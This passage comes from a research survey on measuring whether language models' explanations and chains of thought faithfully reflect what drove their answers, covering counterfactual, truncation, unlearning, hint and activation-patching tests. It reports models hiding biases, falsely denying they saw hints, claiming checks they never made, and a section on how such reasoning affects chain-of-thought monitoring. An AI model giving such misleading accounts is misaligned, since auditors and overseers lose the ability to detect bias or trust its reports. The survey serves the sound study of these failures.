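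To fix this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot the two mention rates for each length and calculate the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. F-AUROC is 0.5 when mentions carry no information and 1 when they are perfect, and it doesn't depend on how rare decisive words are. The concise and the wordy model above would each get about 0.88. A single model that could produce both kinds of explanation on request would get 0.93.

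Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and all the measures rose with task accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a related result for models that rewrite an input to try to change their own answer. The share of rewrites that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which uses a different measure, found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

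Large models can still give explanations that leave out what changed their answer. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it implies that the older man is outdoors. The model assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the description doesn't settle the matter, and its explanation was that he might be sweeping inside. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it assigned a 93.8% probability to the answer that he is outdoors, and its explanation was that he is sweeping the ground. The second explanation doesn't mention the building's colour.

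Better scores on these common-sense questions may be weak evidence of faithfulness about the factors that worry an auditor. A model that answers such questions correctly probably does so for reasons people would accept, so its explanation can be both plausible and faithful. Siegel and colleagues warn that if models tend to conceal reasons people would object to, such as a demographic bias, these tests will overestimate the models' faithfulness.

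### Changing whole concepts

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test such factors directly. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

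Inserting a random adjective would be unlikely to reveal this. Matton and colleagues also object that the word-insertion test examines the explanation of the altered question, which may not be representative of the explanation the model gives for the original. Their own method works with whole concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions in which one of them is different or missing.
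2. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version from the model they are testing, and estimate how much each concept affects its answers.
3. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they present each concept as a reason.
4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the rates of mention.

A question may contain only three or four concepts, which is very few for a correlation. Matton and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that combines information from all the questions in a dataset. They took 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

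| Faithfulness score (90% interval) | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model scores highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance, so this result may not contradict the trend with size. The individual answers are more informative than the scores.

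One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this can't be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who asked for help. The behaviour was just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for declining to choose. The information about wealth had evidently contributed, perhaps because developers train models to be careful with questions about social groups, but GPT-4o's explanations never cited it.

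GPT-3.5 scored fairly high on this question (0.72) because its answers depended on the men's behaviour and its explanations cited that behaviour. The men's wealth affected its answers nearly as much, but its explanations gave wealth as a reason only 2% of the time. When Matton and colleagues swapped the two men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent. An auditor would probably worry more about GPT-3.5, whose social bias is not apparent from its high score, than about GPT-4o, whose much lower score of −0.34 on the same question mostly reflects undisclosed caution.

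The explanations for the medical questions have similar omissions. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice and later refuses food and fluids, and the model has to choose a long-term treatment. The description of her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

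The method relies on GPT-4o to write the altered questions and judge the explanations, and GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally did this work well but made some errors. Their method can also fail when concepts are correlated. If a researcher removes an applicant's gender but leaves in that she captained a women's football team, the model can still infer her gender, and the measured effect of gender will be too small.

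### What a mention doesn't show

The word-insertion tests, including the correlational one, only check whether the inserted word or a form of it appears in the explanation. If researchers insert "joyous" and the model writes "happy", the test counts this as an omission. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, but their T5 models had learned to imitate short human explanations. Current models paraphrase freely, so that finding may not hold for them.

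Many of the altered sentences are also strange. Siegel and colleagues inserted "takeout" into one sentence to produce "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall", and Llama 2 no longer agreed that a bald person in front of a brick wall fits this description. It is hard to say what a faithful explanation of that answer would be, or what we could learn from it about ordinary inputs. In 2024 they had a language model judge which insertions made sense and kept the best 20%. In 2025 they found that many of these were still highly unnatural and kept only the best 5%. They still inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so the results don't show how models treat nouns, numbers or names.

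The test also does not check the logic of the explanation. Llama 2 was given a text saying that two men were having drinks at a table, and had to judge the sentence "Two insubordinate people are drinking". It answered "contradiction", and explained that two men having drinks "does not imply insubordinate people are drinking". That reasoning supports the answer "neutral", but the explanation still passes the test because it contains the word "insubordinate".

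Sia and colleagues try to test the explanation's logic. Suppose a picture shows a man playing a guitar, the sentence is "The man is asleep", and the model answers "contradiction", explaining that a man who is playing a guitar is not asleep. They would use the explanation to rewrite the sentence as "The man is playing a guitar", which the model should accept. If it still answers "contradiction", they conclude that the explanation doesn't match how the model decides.

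The rewriting is the difficult part. If the sentence is "The boy is outside" and the explanation is that tire swings are usually outside, simple substitution produces "The boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting from a few examples, and its sentences were reasonably close to human-written ones. The method also assumes that the stated reason is enough to account for the answer, so it can reject an explanation that is true but incomplete. Like the other tests that change the input, it compares a model's outputs across cases, so some critics argue that such tests measure only self-consistency.

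## Testing chains of thought

Because a model writes its chain of thought before it answers, researchers can ask whether different reasoning would have led to a different answer. This question doesn't apply to an explanation written after the answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness concerns whether the text reflects how the model reached its decision, which the word-insertion tests examine. Causal faithfulness concerns whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. They recommend measuring the two separately because a chain of thought can have either without the other.

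Suppose the hospital's model rejects every applicant whose licence field is empty. For one of them it writes "She has no licence, so she cannot take the post", then outputs "reject". If a researcher deletes the reasoning, the model still rejects her, because the empty field is still in the input. The stated reason is the real one, but the answer doesn't depend on the model writing it down.

Another applicant has a licence and a foreign surname. The surname makes the model more likely to write that her experience is too narrow, and after writing this, the model rejects her. If a researcher changes the sentence to "Her experience is broad enough", the model accepts her. This time the answer *y* depends entirely on the written reasoning *r*, but the surname influenced *r*, which never mentions it.

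An auditor looking for discrimination needs explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness matters to her less directly. If a model has to write out the steps to reach its answer, something relevant to the decision must appear in the text, but nothing guarantees this if the model can reach its answer without them.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for dependence by editing the reasoning and asking for the answer again. Most of them worked at the AI company Anthropic, and their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters. One of the questions concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to say what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by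 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The researchers made four kinds of edit:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence. If the answer is already the same after one sentence of five, the other four probably made no difference.
- They had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, and let the model under test continue from there.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning. If the model had encoded useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, its accuracy should fall.
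- They replaced the reasoning with filler, a row of dots. If the dots raised accuracy too, the benefit of a chain of thought might come from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text says.

In the Huhulian example, the inserted mistake was 20% in place of 24%. The model continued to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as the closest option, but the original 7.2% is slightly closer.)

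For the truncations and the mistakes, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. Their score is the area above this curve. It is 0 if the answer never changes, and higher the more the answer depends on the reasoning.

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
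|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning helped. LogiQA has the second-highest dependence scores, although the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, so it presumably made right answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones.

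The dots did not improve accuracy and slightly reduced it on some tasks, while paraphrasing made almost no difference. Lanham and colleagues conclude that neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording explains why chains of thought help. Both conclusions apply to one model from 2023, which had not been trained to use rows of dots. Paraphrasing also removes only information hidden in the wording, so a good paraphrase would preserve any signal in the choice of which facts to mention.

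The mistake test can err in both directions. A model that corrects the inserted mistake in the next sentence will return to its original answer, and will score as if that answer did not depend on its reasoning. A model may also adopt the mistake because it is now part of the prompt, and score as if it relied on its reasoning, even though its original answer came from somewhere else. Lanham and colleagues write that reasoning can be faithful even when the answer was already settled, and unfaithful even when it wasn't. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

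*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) applied the same four edits to two models that take sound as input, AF3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, using "lorem ipsum" as filler. Both models changed their answers much more often when the researchers truncated the reasoning, added errors to it or replaced it with filler. The paper calls this high faithfulness, but it is evidence only that the answers depended on the reasoning, which could still misdescribe the recording.

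*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses synthetic problems in which the researchers control every step. They replace a value in the intermediate step with a random one, then measure how much the probabilities of the final answer change and how often the answer stays the same. For example, a model might solve (2 + 3) × 4 by writing 5 × 4 and then 20. If the researchers change the 5 to a 9, a model that works step by step will output 36, while a model that still outputs 20 got its answer without using the intermediate step.

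Dependence on the text isn't always desirable, because the answer may depend on the wrong part of it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how much an answer depends on reasoning steps that shouldn't affect it. Answers that depended more on such steps tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.88 across models and datasets. Across whole chains of thought, however, unfaithfulness had no clear association with the answer's uncertainty.

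Many of these studies look only at questions that the model answered correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which corrupts individual steps and examines the network's internal states, calls this standard practice. This restriction separates errors of reasoning from failures at the task, but it may leave out most unfaithful chains of thought. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69% of the chains of thought that human annotators had labelled unfaithful for *FaithCoT-Bench* led to wrong answers.

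### When the model already knows the answer

Running every edit on every model takes a lot of compute, so Lanham and colleagues also asked each question with and without a chain of thought and counted how often the answer stayed the same. If it usually did, the model depended little on its reasoning, which they took as a sign of unfaithfulness. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

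The large model's high accuracy is a simpler explanation for some of this. On ARC Easy, it was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers must agree on at least 92% of the questions, even if its mistakes never coincided. A model that does this well without written reasoning can't score as faithful on this measure, even if the reasoning it writes accurately describes what it does.

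*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment with three families of open models. In the Llama 2 family, larger models again depended less on their reasoning. In the Pythia DPO family, the smallest models also gave the same answer with and without reasoning, which made them look unfaithful. These models could hardly do the tasks. Their answers stayed the same because they were biased toward certain answer letters, and a model that nearly always picks option A will pick it with or without a chain of thought.

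To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often a model without a chain of thought picked the same letter as before. They then divided the original rate of agreement by this rate. Suppose two models each give the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of four-option questions. The first tends to pick certain letters whatever the options say, so it picks the same letter after shuffling 90% of the time, and its corrected score is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1.0. The second picks the correct answer wherever it appears, so its letter stays the same only about 25% of the time. Its corrected score is 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6, which counts as much less faithful.

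After the correction, a model's accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in its unfaithfulness score, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is unlikely to measure faithfulness. If it did, every highly accurate model with plausible explanations would have to reason differently from people whenever it did a task well. Some of the correlation may come from the correction itself, because a model that can find the right answer will still choose it when its position changes, so the model's score is divided by a small number. The objection doesn't depend on the correlation, because the same point follows arithmetically from the ARC Easy figures.

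Bentham and colleagues suspect that capable models store the content of their reasoning steps in their parameters and can use it without writing it down. This matches the case of the unlicensed applicant, where the written reason was true but the model could have made its decision without it.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) provides evidence that getting the same answer with and without reasoning is not a good proxy for unfaithfulness. Models mostly gave the same answer both ways when they already strongly favoured it, but unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where they had only a weak preference.

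### Making the model forget a step

After a researcher deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning, such as one stating that metals conduct electricity, the network can still use that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge from the network. Marasović also co-wrote this paper, and the experiment resembles one that she and Bentham had proposed.

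One test splits a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, it briefly retrains a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable, changing only a part of the network where earlier research suggests models store facts. The copy then answers the original question without a chain of thought. If the retraining changes the answer for any one of the sentences, the test counts the chain of thought as faithful. It also scores each sentence by how much the probability of the original answer falls.

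*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which uses the same procedure, gives the quantity that the retraining reduces:

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π_new / π_old)^β)

π_old is the probability that the original model gives the sentence, π_new is the probability that the retrained copy gives it, and β is a setting. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, the loss starts at 1.39, when the two probabilities are equal, and falls to 0.81 when the new one is half the old. A second term penalises the copy for changing its behaviour on sentences from other chains of thought.

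Tutek and colleagues tested four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used three controls to check the retraining. It reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, the retrained copies kept 95% to 99.5% of their answers. Their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by no more than about 0.3 points.

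The share of chains of thought that counted as faithful ranged from 22% to 71%. Tutek and colleagues also ran the mistake test on the same models, and making a model forget a step changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. They regard their figures as a lower bound because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. The retraining may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

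The score is a lower bound only if every change of answer comes from losing the knowledge in the sentence, and the controls don't quite establish this. When the copies keep 95% of their answers on other questions, the other 5% change by accident. If the answer under test changed by accident at the same rate, a chain of thought with five sentences would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one accidental change. The risk may be higher, because the sentence shares words and subject matter with the question under test. Researchers could check by making the model forget an irrelevant sentence on the same subject. If the answer changed nearly as often, the score would mostly reflect damage to the network.

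Tutek and colleagues offer two further results in support of their method. More thorough forgetting correlated with more frequent changes of answer, at 0.935. They read this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful, but increasing damage to the model would produce the same pattern. They also had the retrained copies write new chains of thought, and a language model judged that between 67% and 94% of these supported a different answer from the old ones. However, they had selected cases in which the copy also changed its answer when it wrote a chain of thought, so the new reasoning would be expected to support a different answer.

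The unlearning test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. This excludes the problems whose answers depend most on the text, such as algebra problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps. The test is therefore better understood as evidence about explanatory faithfulness, since it examines whether the written steps match the knowledge the network uses when it answers without them. It doesn't measure causal faithfulness in the sense of Lanham and colleagues.

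How important a step looked to people was only weakly related to how much it mattered. Tutek and colleagues asked participants how strongly individual steps supported the model's answer. The correlation between these ratings and the graded scores was 0.15, or 0.27 after the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the original answer more probable.

### Planting a hint

Researchers often use a variant of the word-insertion test to check whether a chain of thought reports what influenced the answer. They add a cue that suggests a particular answer, and if the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In the best-known early experiment, as Lanham and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues (2023) preceded the question with worked examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. Examples in which the right answer is always option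 A would have this effect. The models gave answers consistent with the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention it.

Those models predate current reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought before responding. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than other models. The difference held for several types of cue, even after the researchers allowed for false positives. The paper suggests that their training may be responsible, because it rewards models according to fixed rules.

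Reasoning models still do not mention some of the cues they use. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises tests in which such models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when a hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

Zaman and Srivastava distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, and object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint. Suppose a prompt says that a colleague thinks the answer is B. One model tries B first, does the arithmetic correctly and confirms it. Another works out that the answer is C, then changes a figure to get B. Neither mentions the colleague, so the hint test gives both the same result, even though the first model's reasoning only leaves out why it began with B and the second's contains a false step.

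Researchers could separate some of these cases by copying the reasoning that a model wrote with the hint into a prompt without the hint, then asking for the answer. If the model still answers B, the hint affected the answer through the written steps, and anyone can check whether those steps are sound. If the model goes back to C, the hint must have affected the earlier answer directly rather than through the written reasoning.

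The objection is convincing for omissions, but a need for brevity doesn't explain why some models falsely wrote that they saw no hint. The hint test is still useful for measuring how often models disclose a particular kind of influence, which is a narrower question than whether their reasoning is faithful.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat an obvious hint differently from the influences that affect its ordinary answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in plain factual questions. They asked a model whether X is larger than Y, and separately whether Y is larger than X. One correct answer must be yes and the other no. If a model regularly gives the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments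 is probably a justification for an answer that had another cause.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. For the reverse question, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and wrongly answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

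The researchers used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it might get one right ten times out of ten and the other no more than five times.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type, such as those about the length of books, leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
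3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The lowest rates also can't be used to rank the models. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of their questions are still ambiguous after filtering, so the few pairs that count against the best models could all be ambiguous. The lowest rate, two pairs out of 4,834, is partly due to caution, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget gave no definite answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With a much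 larger budget, it did this on only 6.5%, and it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

A contradiction between two answers may also have an innocent cause. The order of the names could affect which facts a model recalls, and its reasoning could then follow faithfully from those facts. For example, a model might recall one release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and another when it comes second. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, for the typical model with enough cases to analyse, 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts but changed the argument, which recall can't explain. In 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers think that selective changes of fact also suggest motivated reasoning, and they found that the network's internal states partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

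They call the property they measure behavioural faithfulness, and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for an accurate account of the model's internal computation. A model with a hidden bias that always favoured the larger number would pass the test, because its answers to the two questions would be consistent.

Their other experiment used problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They took correct answers and searched the reasoning for plainly illogical steps that the argument relied on and that the model didn't acknowledge as gaps. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which a certain equation has solutions in positive whole numbers. It tried one combination of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then stated that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more.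 The conclusion is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction.

Such a step is bad mathematics but not necessarily unfaithful. If the model did guess the general result from one failed attempt, a chain of thought that jumps from the attempt to the result describes the process quite well, and only the claim to have examined the constraints is false. Models with extended reasoning took these shortcuts less often than models without it, by about 17 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues still expect the shortcuts to persist, because training that rewards correct final answers does not reward a model for making every step valid or acknowledging a gap.

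### Monitorability

Monitorability depends on the monitor and the behaviour as well as on the text, so an unfaithful chain of thought can be monitorable and a faithful one can be hard to monitor. An agent might write that it is opening the answer key "to check the file format". The stated reason is false, but a monitor will still notice the answer key. Another agent might describe its work accurately in 200 pages of dense notation, and a monitor might miss the one line that matters.

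Monitorability is also closely related to causal faithfulness. When a task is so hard that an agent must write out its plan, a monitor can read the plan. But the monitor may miss a plan that the agent can carry out without writing it down, even if every sentence in the chain of thought is true. Lanham and colleagues found that the model depended least on written reasoning for tasks it was already good at. If more capable models can do more without writing, their chains of thought could become less useful to monitors even if they contain no more falsehoods. This would fit OpenAI's forecast that monitoring will become harder as models improve. For the same reason, Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is better suited to discounting an output than to certifying it.

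Training can improve disclosure. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Hase and Potts that used pairs of reversed questions, much like their own, and raised monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points. They also cite a 2025 method by Turpin and colleagues that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. These gains help a monitor who is looking for the influences that the training covered. To find out whether the reasoning has also become more faithful, researchers would need to check how often the trained models report an influence that had no effect.

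## Whether the tests measure faithfulness

To test free-text explanations and chains of thought, researchers usually change the input or the reasoning, run the model again, and compare the outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such comparisons measure self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's outputs. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, but argue that tests which never examine the process behind an answer can't show whether an explanation represents that process accurately.

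### Consistent outputs from separate computations

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a network's answer and explanation could be consistent even if the network computed them with no shared parameters. Suppose the hospital's model has learned to reject people with foreign surnames and has separately learned to write about licences whenever it rejects anyone. Its explanations will agree with its decisions, and with each other, until someone tries an input that separates the two behaviours.

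Parcalabescu and Frank compare the usual tests to a police officer questioning a suspect. If the suspect's story stays consistent after hours of questioning, he may be telling the truth, or the officer may not have found the question that would expose him. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and treat any verdict of "faithful" as provisional. As a precedent, they cite research on natural language inference, where people took some time to notice that trained systems could give correct answers from the second sentence of each pair alone. A test of the network's internal workings would be more like a lie detector, which records signs such as blood pressure that a suspect can't easily suppress.

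They also ran seven earlier tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. Earlier papers had each used their own models and data, so nobody could compare the results. The table gives the share of e-SNLI chains of thought that each test classified as faithful.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | 1% | 47% | 100% |
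| Truncation | 53% | 32% | 0% |
| Filler | 57% | 38% | 0% |
| Inserted mistake | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 59% | 100% |

The GPT-2 column shows that a verdict may have little to do with the text of an explanation. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the input or the reasoning. An unchanged answer counts as a pass in the hint and paraphrase tests and as a failure in the other three, so a reader could predict all five verdicts from how rarely the answer changed, without reading the model's reasoning.

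### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that drive the answer with the parts that drive the explanation. It uses SHAP, an existing method that divides credit for an output among the parts of the input. SHAP scores each word by adding it to many combinations of the other input words, with the rest masked, and averaging the change in the output's probability.

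For the review that contains both "terrible" and "awful", suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 without either word and 0.90 with one or both. "Terrible" adds 0.40 when it comes first and nothing when "awful" is already there, so it gets the average, 0.20, and "awful" gets the same. Deleting one word at a time would have made both look irrelevant. The number of combinations doubles with each additional word and exceeds a billion for a 30-word input, so Parcalabescu and Frank take a random sample, which for 30 words is 61 combinations.

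The measure has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer, and divide each contribution by the sum of their absolute sizes. This gives a list of shares, *a*, in which a negative share means that the word made the answer less likely.
2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results into a second list, *e*.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed:

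CC-SHAP = Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ ÷ (√Σ *a*ⱼ² × √Σ *e*ⱼ²)

Two networks could both label a review "negative" and explain that the acting was terrible, even though one relied mainly on the director's name and the other on the reviewer's complaint about the acting.

| Share of the contribution | Director's name | "acting" | "terrible" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the explanation, in both networks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
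| To the answer, network that relied on the name | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| To the answer, network that relied on the complaint | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.98 |

Human raters would miss this case. CC-SHAP also works without specially altered inputs or a judge to decide whether an explanation mentions something, but it takes about four minutes per example.

The scores in the experiments were mostly close to zero. On e-SNLI, explanations written after the answer averaged −0.11 for Llama 2 7B and 0.13 for its chat version, and −0.08 for Mistral and 0.18 for its chat version. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that chat models tend to be more self-consistent than their base models, although the Falcon models were an exception. They found no trend with size between 7 and 40 billion parameters. The highest average across the three tasks in their main results was 0.35, for GPT-2's chains of thought on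 ComVE. GPT-2 was right 49% of the time on that task, where guessing would give 50%. A model can be consistent and wrong, so this doesn't refute the measure, but it makes a high score hard to interpret.

CC-SHAP also takes no account of what the explanation says. Suppose the network that relied on the director's name had written, "The director's name played no part in this." The name in the input would contribute heavily to that sentence, as it did to the answer, so this false explanation would score highly. A true explanation can also lose points for superficial reasons. If the answer depends 90% on "terrible" and 10% on "acting", while the explanation "terrible acting" depends equally on both, the score is 0.78. Parcalabescu and Frank call similar contributions a necessary condition for faithfulness, but this seems too strict, since a true explanation may need words that mattered little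 to the decision.

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to other tests also applies to their own measure, CC-SHAP. SHAP masks words in the input and records how the output probabilities change, which is a more thorough version of what the tests they criticise do. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, and claim only that it comes a step closer to the model's workings. Other researchers have used the word "faithfulness" less carefully. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose parameters had been compressed to save memory, and used CC-SHAP and the planted-hint test as "widely used faithfulness metrics". It reported that compression reduced faithfulness by up to 3.9%.

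### What a changed answer reveals

Siegel and colleagues reply to the objection in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They argue that if researchers change an input and the model's probabilities shift, the researchers have learned that the model's reasoning process depends, in this context, on what they changed. They can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence. Siegel and colleagues therefore still call their test a test of faithfulness.

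The reply is right about tests that compare an explanation with an observed effect. When the hospital's auditor changes a surname and the decision flips, she knows that the surname mattered, even without seeing the network's parameters. An explanation that denies this is false, not merely inconsistent with another of the model's statements. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) calls such tests "self-consistency checks" and treats them as measures of faithfulness. For example, if a model claims that certain words were important to its prediction, it shouldn't be able to make the same prediction without them. The results varied so much with the model, the task and the kind of explanation that the paper advises against trusting such explanations in general.

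But the objection still holds for everything between the input and the answer. The auditor's experiment shows that the surname mattered but not how. The network might associate the surname with missing documents, or with a district from which the hospital rarely hires. If the explanation cites one of these associations, changing the surname won't show whether the network used it. Changing an input can test an explanation's claims about which inputs mattered, and most explanations also make claims about how they mattered.

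Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism of the hint test is less convincing. They argue that we shouldn't expect even a faithful explanation to mention a cue the model doesn't recognise. That may explain the omission, but if the cue determined the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it still leaves out the cause.

Siegel and colleagues also doubt that examining a network's internal activity would be enough to measure faithfulness. They cite Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Burns and colleagues designed to detect from this activity when a network's answer contradicts what it "knows". Farquhar and colleagues later found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues expect that measuring faithfulness reliably will take a combination of internal and external tests.

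### Activation patching

A network processes a text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, its activations, for every word. Researchers can copy these numbers from one run of the model into another and see what changes. This technique, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original question and save all its activations.
2. Run it on an altered question that has a different answer.
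3. Run it on the altered question again, but put back the saved activations for one word at one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.90 for the original review and 0.20 for a version with "wonderful" in place of "terrible". If restoring the original activations for one word at one layer raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.65, the effect is 0.45, and those activations carry much of the information behind the answer. Repeating this step for every word and layer produces a grid of effects. A text of 20 words in a network of 30 layers takes 600 runs.

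In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) make one grid for the answer and another for the explanation, averaging over the explanation's words. They then compare the grids by cosine similarity, as CC-SHAP does with its two lists, and call the result causal faithfulness. They argue that the contributions of input words show which features matter but not how the model processes them, and that including the layers comes closer to showing this processing.

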